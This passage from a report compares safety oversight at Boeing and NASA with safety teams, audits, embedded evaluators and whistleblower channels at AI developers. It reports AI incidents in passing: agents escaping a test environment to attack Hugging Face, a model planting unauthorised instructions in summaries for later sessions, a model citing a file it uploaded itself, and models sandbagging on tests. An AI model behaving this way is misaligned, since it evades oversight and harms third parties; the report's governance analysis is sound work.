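The scheme is a form of embedding. Members of the unit know the aircraft and can talk to its designers every day, which a government inspector cannot. But those designers may be their friends, and their managers may be waiting for a signature to deliver an aircraft.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, one faulty sensor caused a flight control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated and published its report in September 2020. The report drew on a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee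 also described cases in which such employees raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA.

The survey is strong evidence of pressure because Boeing conducted it for its own use, two years before the first crash. But it covered pressure in general, so it cannot show that pressure caused the flaws in MCAS. Boeing's engineers also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds, which is the kind of mistake people can make without being pressured.

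In August 2020 the FAA proposed fines of $1.25 million against Boeing over its 787 factory in South Carolina. It alleged that managers had put pressure on some members of the unit. It also alleged that these members reported to managers outside the approved structure, and it treated that reporting line as part of the violation.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law bans supervisors at companies that build airliners from interfering with members of these units. Interference includes harassment, threats and giving members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. The law also requires the FAA to approve new members individually and to assign its own advisers to communicate with them directly.

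### The expert panel and Speak Up

The same law required an expert panel to review safety culture and delegated approval at companies like Boeing. The FAA appointed 24 members in January 2023, and they published their report in February 2024. They studied more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people.

By then, Boeing had restructured the management of its approval unit to give members more protection from the people running aircraft programmes. The panel found that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it thought retaliation was still possible, especially through managers' decisions about salaries and the ranking of employees for furlough (temporary unpaid leave). This finding does not show how often retaliation occurred.

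A dispute that became public in April 2024 shows why performance reviews matter. An engineers' union said that two Boeing engineers acting for the FAA had received poor reviews after they insisted in 2022 that the company redo part of its safety analysis. Boeing said it had investigated and found no evidence of retaliation. These accounts don't establish whether the reviews were retaliation, but colleagues who heard about them could easily have concluded that pressing a safety concern would hurt their own reviews.

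Boeing introduced its concern channel, Speak Up, in 2019. The panel found that employees were confused about which of the company's reporting systems to use and when. It also questioned whether the systems could ensure open communication without retaliation, because managers who decided on employees' appraisals, pay and promotion could also be involved in investigating their safety reports. Like some of the nuclear programmes, Speak Up gave employees a separate channel for raising concerns but did not always keep their managers out of the follow-up.

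In January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, the cover of an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing later said that Speak Up submissions in the first months of that year had increased more than fivefold from the year before. Boeing was urging staff to report problems at the time, and the accident gave them another reason to, so the rise is weak evidence of whether the factory had become more or less safe. It suggests that many employees had previously known of problems that they did not report or did not think worth reporting.

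In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee outside the approval unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The alleged pressure came after the restructuring and the 2020 law, but by the FAA's account the member refused, at least at first, and the agency found out.

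The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. In late September 2025 the agency let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. This resembles the occasional outside audits in the economic models, but Boeing's staff know which weeks are theirs, so the alternation deters less than random checks would. If the FAA published a comparison of the defects found in Boeing's weeks and its own, that would be more useful than another survey.

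### Do reporting lines look guilty only in hindsight?

Investigators who look for awkward reporting lines and ignored warnings after an aircraft has crashed will almost certainly find a few, because every large organisation has some. This objection is serious in the case of Challenger. Vaughan wrote in *Theorizing disaster* that mistakes in the documentary record led her to a revisionist account of the launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how NASA came to accept the O-ring problem because shuttles kept returning after each repair. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of departures from the rules "the normalization of deviance". Engineers who feared the cold did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

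The Rogers Commission wrote that nobody could blame the outside advisory panel for failing to prevent accidents that seemed probable only in hindsight, but it judged NASA's own safety staff more harshly. Some of the difference is justified because the staff were closer to the data.

Hindsight cannot explain criticisms that people made before the accident.

| Year | Source | Warning | Later loss |
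|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | General Accounting Office | Safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from activities they oversaw | Columbia, 2003 |
| 1998 | RAF airworthiness review team | Resources for the Nimrod were shrinking while demands on it grew | XV230, 2006 |
| 1999 | Shuttle Independent Assessment Team | NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough | Columbia, 2003 |
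| 2002 | Space Shuttle Competitive Source Task Force | No independent safety function could halt a critical part of a mission | Columbia, 2003 |
| 2016 | Boeing's internal survey | Many employees acting for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure | 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 |

The 2002 task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. None of these people knew which accident was coming, but most of them criticised the same arrangements that the later inquiries did.

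But these warnings were selected after the accidents. Organisations that never had an accident must have received similar ones, and some reports were reassuring. In 1996 the outside advisory panel concluded that NASA's plan to hand much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks. A fair test would have to compare all the warnings and reassurances with what happened.

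NASA's safe flights also don't show whether making the centres' safety offices depend on programme money increased the danger. Under that arrangement, shuttles flew 87 times without a loss between Challenger and Columbia. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would be about 42%. If dependence on programme money had doubled the risk to 1 in 50, the chance would still be about 17%, so the record is compatible with either no effect or a doubling of the risk.

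An auditor could have made some of the inquiries' findings without an accident. Looking at a job description could have revealed that one division chief at Johnson reviewed work that was partly their own. By asking a few questions after a meeting, an auditor could have learned that QinetiQ's representative approved reports without having read them. Reading the rules on pay could have revealed that managers at Boeing could influence the pay of people who were supposed to act for the regulator.

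## Where safety teams sit inside AI developers

AI developers use the name "safety team" for people who do at least three different jobs. Safety researchers try to make models safer, for example by training them to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon. Release evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities and advise on whether the company may release it. Internal safety auditors, if the company has any, check whether it followed its own safety rules and whether those rules are adequate. The same person can do two of these jobs in one week.

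The evidence about auditors does not apply equally to everyone who works on safety at an AI developer. Safety researchers are more like welders than weld inspectors, and separating them from model development would only make them worse at their work. Release evaluators are similar to the engineers who held NASA's technical authority, who had to know the hardware well but also be able to refuse a waiver. The Gujarat experiment and the surveys of pressure on heads of audit apply most directly to auditors, whose whole job is to report on other people's work. The effect of merging safety with research therefore depends on which of these jobs the company has moved.

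### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since 2024. That year it disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems that might endanger humanity, after both team leaders resigned. In May 2024 it announced a Safety and Security Committee, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. The committee at first included the chief executive, Sam Altman. After a 90-day review, it became a committee of the board, without Altman and with the power to delay a release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

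SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reports that the company had already reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to work together more closely. OpenAI thus separated oversight from management at board level while bringing its safety staff closer to its research and policy staff. Later in 2024 it broke up its AGI Readiness team and moved the work to other teams.

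In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July. Days later Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving too.

Heidecke's departure followed a larger reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was Vice President of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. If so, the reporting line may have changed less than Glaese's new title suggests.

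OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. The press reported Chen's memo only on 10 July, the day before the attack began, so the merger is unlikely to have caused it.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

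OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and included a spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

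In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether several specialists with a common manager still amount to a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had an overview of all the work, whereas OpenAI says Jain has one.

Safety depends partly on whether someone has the time and the duty to combine the specialists' findings. At Davis-Besse, separate groups saw the warning signs and nobody connected them in time. Similarly, a model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving other models might pass each specialist's test and still be dangerous. A manager with three specialists could spot this as easily as a single team could, if she receives their full results and isn't also doing the rest of a head of safety's job.

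Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists further departures that summer, including Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The list does not show why they left. People leave fast-growing technology companies for many reasons, including intense competition to hire them. Whatever their reasons, they take knowledge with them. The shuttle programme predicted such a loss when Boeing moved its damage analysis from California to Houston.

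### The argument for merging safety with research

Chen defended the merger much as an advocate of embedding safety teams would. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes him as saying that safety needs "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

He has a good case where safety research is concerned. Much of a model's behaviour comes from how the company trains it, so a researcher who is present when colleagues choose the training data can prevent a fault that an outsider would only discover afterwards. A team that first sees the model when it is finished can do little except ask for a delay. Economic models of delegation also support leaving decisions to the better-informed people when everyone wants roughly the same thing.

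Glaese's background also counts in favour of the arrangement, because OpenAI put its safety teams under someone who was already head of alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend.

The case against the merger is stronger for release evaluators. According to aidatumpoint's commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Glaese reports to Chen. If so, a disagreement about delaying a model would go from Jain to Glaese and then to Chen, the executive in charge of the research that produced the model. This would be the shared-superior arrangement, with a superior who is fairly close to the work.

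Chen acknowledged in his memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after much shorter intervals, and that this increased the demands on safety. He gave this as a reason for integration. Evaluators are also most likely to feel pressure under these conditions, because each test takes up a larger share of the time before launch.

OpenAI could keep safety researchers inside the research organisation and have a smaller group, with a different superior, run or repeat the tests that decide a release. That group would have to stay competent, which could be hard because good evaluators may prefer to work where the models are made. The auditors at Davis-Besse were also separate from the engineers, but this did not help them notice the deposits on the reactor lid.

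### Boards and their sources of information

The Safety and Security Committee sits above this chain. At the time of the 2024 change, its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and its other members were the head of a technology company, a retired general and a former general counsel. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's practices. His doubts should make him less likely to accept a vague summary as reassurance.

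But the committee relies on OpenAI's leaders, who, according to Quartz, brief it on the safety evaluations of major releases. If an evaluator's doubts are dropped from the draft before the briefing, the committee will not know it has a reason to use its power to delay the release.

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, says the usual weakness of boards is that directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. A chief risk officer can tell directors how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit's task is to tell them how far to trust that estimate.

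OpenAI's board also has an audit committee. Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY Mellon, joined the board in July 2026 to chair the committee, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* presents the appointment as a way to strengthen financial oversight. An audit department that reported to this committee would have the reporting line that professional standards recommend, but it would need more than accountants to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good.

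Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove some of its directors, and its board has to approve changes to its main safety policy. Schuett reported both arrangements, along with a Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind that was mostly concerned with the company's ethical principles. He found no sign in what developers had published by 2024 that they had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. He noted that they might have had these under other names, and some may have added them since.

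Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says he leads much of its safety work. A founder is harder to dismiss than an employee and can speak to the chief executive as a near equal, but is also likely to have more at stake in the company's success than an ordinary auditor.

Google, Meta and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a White House accord that calls for outside evaluation. Readers cannot tell from a company's signature who appraises its safety staff or who can overrule them.

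### Checking a company against rules it wrote itself

Suppose an AI developer's safety policy requires a test for biological weapons knowledge on the final version of every model. An auditor compares the test log with the release record and finds that staff tested a version saved three weeks before the final one, then kept training the model. The auditor can report this without knowing any biology, but managers who want to launch the model may argue that the extra three weeks of training didn't matter.

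The evidence on auditors applies best to AI in checks of this kind, because someone whose promotion depends on the launch manager has the same reason to describe the gap as a "documentation discrepancy".

The comparison weakens when the auditor asks whether the test was adequate. A nuclear auditor can check a weld against a qualified procedure and fixed acceptance criteria, under a federal rule that the plant's owner cannot change. AI has few such technical requirements. Schuett wrote that best practices for assessing the risks of advanced models had not yet emerged, and that the methods looked much less sophisticated than those in nuclear power and aviation.

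Developers also write most of their own safety rules. Schuett described policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that all committed the companies to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. He pointed out that a pause would be so expensive that the people involved have strong reasons to find the safeguards adequate. They could also change the rule. If a company relaxes a requirement and then releases a model that meets the new version, it has not broken its policy, and an auditor who checks only for compliance will report no problem. The auditor would also need to examine who proposed the change, on what evidence, and whether a particular model's release depended on it.

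AI is easier to audit than a factory in one respect, because a saved copy of a model stays the same. A second team can repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same copy, whereas the college staff in Gujarat had to repeat readings days or weeks later, when the chimney might have been emitting something different. The two teams' results may still differ because some testers are better at bringing out what a model can do. Unlike a chimney, a model might also detect a test and perform below its ability.

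### Proposals for an internal audit function

Schuett argued that developers should set up an internal audit function that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. It could question how the company decides which tests to run, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. It could use meetings, interviews and documents to find out whether staff follow the intent of the safety policy or only its formal requirements. It could also receive concerns from employees.

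He acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. Surveys of heads of audit in other industries support his worries about capture and competence.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, write that an audit can examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the company's governance (how it makes decisions). They rate audits of models as the most direct but the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date, since people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. They rate audits of governance as the cheapest, and expect the findings to last longest because decision-making structures rarely change.

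OpenAI's record fits that last expectation poorly. Between February and July 2026 it dissolved one safety team, put the others under a new vice president and, by either account, divided its work on catastrophic risk among subject leaders. An audit completed in January of who could stop a release would have been out of date by the summer. Reorganising the safety teams should probably prompt a new audit, whatever the schedule.

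Cheap governance audits can also miss failures to act on known risks, as Gomez and colleagues illustrate with Equifax, an American credit agency that suffered a large data breach in 2017. The company had risk registers and written incident procedures, but staff had not fixed a known weakness that intruders then used.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. In-house auditors know the systems and can keep confidential information inside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent but may also want to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in specialists when needed. They warn that auditors recruited from a safety team should not check controls they recently helped design.

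The pace of AI development makes audits hard to time. Other industries typically audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major model appeared about every 110 days, which would put three releases between annual audits. They suggest rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and offer more limited assurance. Even these would take up 38% to 51% of a 110-day interval, and Chen's memo suggests that OpenAI's intervals have become shorter. More frequent audits would also take time away from safety work, because the staff who answer the auditors' questions are often the ones doing that work.

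The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many of the leading developers have signed, requires a company to assign responsibility for checking whether its risk management is adequate and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can choose who does the checking.

Other researchers put more weight on external auditors. A 2026 proposal defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification with secure access to non-public information. It sets out four levels of audit, from a review of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that would still work if someone were trying to deceive the auditor. Most of the audits described in this report, including QinetiQ's work on the Nimrod, would have had difficulty meeting the highest level.

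### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October, with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove details in narrow categories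 agreed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

This is a large change from 2025, when METR based its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models mostly on the company's answers to detailed questions, and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence itself.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four conditions Anthropic sets for outside evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Only METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's risk report, has the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish.

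Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but conceded that the comparison was imperfect. An examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, and the bank did not choose the examiner. METR can publish a criticism but cannot make Anthropic act on it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer people can check the team's reasoning.

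An earlier METR project gives some idea of how redactions work in practice. On 5 November METR published a report, separate from the embedded team's work, which found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that METR had reached its conclusions independently, and accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but he acknowledged that Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep them secret. METR still published the finding, although it was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

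### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement named METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire will also publish its findings.

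Goodfire's work is closest to safety research, while Apollo and METR will examine how models behave. Transluce comes nearest to auditing because it will check other people's tests. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If so, the programme omits the work to which the evidence about independent auditors applies most directly.

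Altman had promised in September that outsiders would have "employee-like access", but critics say the terms fall well short of that. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI selects which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If any other employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety research group, said in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages.

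OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of its terms protect the assessors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

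Time may limit the assessors as much as secrecy does. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in all and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Four months is much better than six days. Six weeks may be enough to judge a set of tests, but probably not to learn which of the company's written procedures people ignore.

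### The five tests applied to OpenAI and Anthropic

| Test | OpenAI's safety teams | OpenAI's outside assessors | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Jain, then Glaese and reportedly Chen | Their own employers, which OpenAI chose | METR, which Anthropic chose |
| Unedited findings | Research and safety managers; company leaders brief the board committee | The assessors | METR's six staff |
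| Scope and access | Early involvement in models and launches | Agreed with OpenAI; limits on interviews, no Slack | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, privileged information and model architecture |
| Closing or publishing | Board committee can delay a release | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
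| When overruled | Appeal to research leaders; the board committee if the dispute reaches it | Apollo can disclose a refusal or the effect of a redaction | Can dispute redactions in public |

METR has a stronger position at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI on access and publication, and about the same position on careers. Both companies chose their own assessors and can presumably decline to invite them back, so an assessor that wants to continue its research has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it takes no money. Neither company has adopted anything like Gujarat's system of assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, which dealt with this problem.

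These outside checks also affect how far OpenAI can rely on embedded safety teams. In the earlier worked example, embedding did better than separation only if an outsider was likely enough to discover a concealed defect. If no outsider compares OpenAI's conduct with its commitments, a release evaluator who omits an awkward result is less likely to be caught, which gives the evaluator's managers more influence.

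The White House accord of 29 September could fill some of this gap. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI has presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. If an assessment that never looks at compliance can satisfy the accord, its standard for an external auditor is much weaker than a nuclear plant's.

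By late November 2026, METR's team had been inside Anthropic for about six weeks, and OpenAI had only just signed its agreements with Transluce and Apollo. If the work started on signing, Transluce would finish around the end of December and Apollo in mid-March. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence model release decisions. Illinois is due to require audits of AI developers from 2028, and a company could not end these by declining to renew an agreement.

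## Employee concern channels inside AI developers

Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic can read test results and question staff, but they will often need a willing employee to tell them that a manager ignored a missed test. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its main technical contact with METR. The company says the three mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. Like many of the nuclear cases, the dispute is about whether staff can report a danger without losing their jobs, but AI employees have far less legal protection than nuclear workers.

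### Severance terms and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

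A nuclear supervisor can use shifts, appraisals and promotions to try to keep a technician quiet, but none of these affect someone who has resigned. Equity does affect former employees, who otherwise have the least to fear from talking. In the terms of the economic models, the company could offer a large favour at little cost to itself.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who made confidential information about risks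 public after other routes had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws cover reports of illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The hardest request for a company to accept is that it protect employees who disclose confidential information as a last resort. An employee could be wrong about the risk or about whether the other routes had failed, and the company could not make a published design secret again.

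The following month, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and non-disclosure terms were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). A group of senators also questioned the company. *Letter to OpenAI*, from Senator Schatz's office, asks the company to describe its reporting channels "and to whom those channels report", a request close to the first two tests of independence.

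Two other episodes from that year concern access to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, wrote a memo about the risk of foreign espionage and shared it with directors after a security incident. He said in an interview, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, that the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing it. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed, and said the concerns he had raised were not the reason. In March 2024 the board completed an inquiry into its own attempt to remove Sam Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to give the inquiry's investigators information confidentially.

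### The channels companies have published

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024. Employees can go to a manager, to departments such as human resources and legal, or to a hotline, the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. The company's own staff or lawyers follow up. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, directs employees to the same policy if they think the company is breaking the framework. A report about a skipped biological weapons test would therefore go through the same channels as one about expenses or harassment. This gives the reporter some cover, because using a general-purpose channel reveals little about the subject of the report, but the person who first reads it may not understand it.

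Anthropic set up a narrower channel for reporting breaches of its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, staff can anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer regularly reports substantial cases and overall trends to the board. Reports about the officer's own conduct can go to one or more directors instead. Anthropic also promised not to keep non-disparagement terms secret or use them in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

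The officer at that time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He was senior enough to act on a report and had the technical knowledge to understand it, but he also shared responsibility for the research that a report might delay. The exception for complaints about the officer helps only when the employee blames him personally. An employee who thinks the research organisation as a whole is cutting corners would still be taking that concern to one of its leaders.

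Google DeepMind's staff mainly rely on Google's company-wide concern channels. Google's code of conduct directs employees to managers, human resources, an ethics and compliance department and a helpline, and bans retaliation. The compliance department benefits from being distant from the AI researchers, since Google has many other businesses and a delayed model matters less to it than to OpenAI or Anthropic. But the department has to rely on those researchers to explain a highly technical subject.

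Published policies specify who should receive a report but give little detail about what happens to it afterwards. None of these three companies has given outsiders the kind of access to case files that the NRC's evaluators had at Millstone.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

In September 2026 OpenAI added a different kind of channel, for reports of model misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI dated 16 September, came with six such reports. In one, an unreleased model had written unauthorised instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, which a later session of the model would read. Outlook India's *You Are Freed* quotes a passage in which the model wrote that the reader was free of the roles that bind other chatbots.

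Any OpenAI employee can flag an example of AI misalignment for possible public disclosure. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Technical staff establish what happened and what remains uncertain, then decide whether to publish and which facts they can share. They also check whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company who should hear about it privately first.

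Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks.

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, especially if a third party is involved | None fixed |

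When a case affects a third party, OpenAI's security, legal and disclosure obligations take precedence over the framework. The company aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible but may wait, for example if a model has found an unknown weakness in widely used software. Waiting is sensible in such a case because an early report could show criminals how to exploit the weakness.

Under the targets, OpenAI would have disclosed some earlier cases much sooner. In one of the six incidents, which The Indian Express dates to October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it as a source. OpenAI published the incident about 11 months later. If someone had flagged it at once and it had gone into the second track, the public would have known in under three weeks. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the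 attack on Hugging Face would have gone into the large-investigation track. OpenAI has set deadlines only for the cases that are easiest to publish, so this track has none, even though it covers the cases in which outsiders have the most at stake.

An employee can request disclosure, but ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that technical staff make the decision, and press accounts of the framework describe no appeal. Since July the safety teams have reported to a research leader, so the people who decide whether to publish a model's failure belong to the organisation that built it. They are also best able to understand the failure. A simple safeguard would be to publish the number of flags, how many led to a report and how many are still open after 12 business days. Readers could not check each refusal, but they could see whether most flags led to no report.

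The framework also covers only concerns about a model's behaviour. An engineer who sees a model hide a mistake can flag it, but one who sees a manager shorten a test to meet a launch date has to use the ordinary channels.

Staff at OpenAI apparently had a concern of the second kind before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress citing a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months earlier. They said OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the channel worked in the narrow sense that the warning reached people who could act on it, but the schedule took priority, as it had at Davis-Besse.

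### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text to catch misbehaviour. People at OpenAI already disagreed about whether companies should keep that text readable. The company treated the article as a possible leak of its designs.

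Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. OpenAI's security investigators called in several employees, including Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyse the Hugging Face attack. Some of the three had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same hour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals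 to 1 October.

Their jobs involved contact with outsiders. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak dealt with METR on the Hugging Face investigation and had complained internally that METR might not get enough access. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, who ran research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development.

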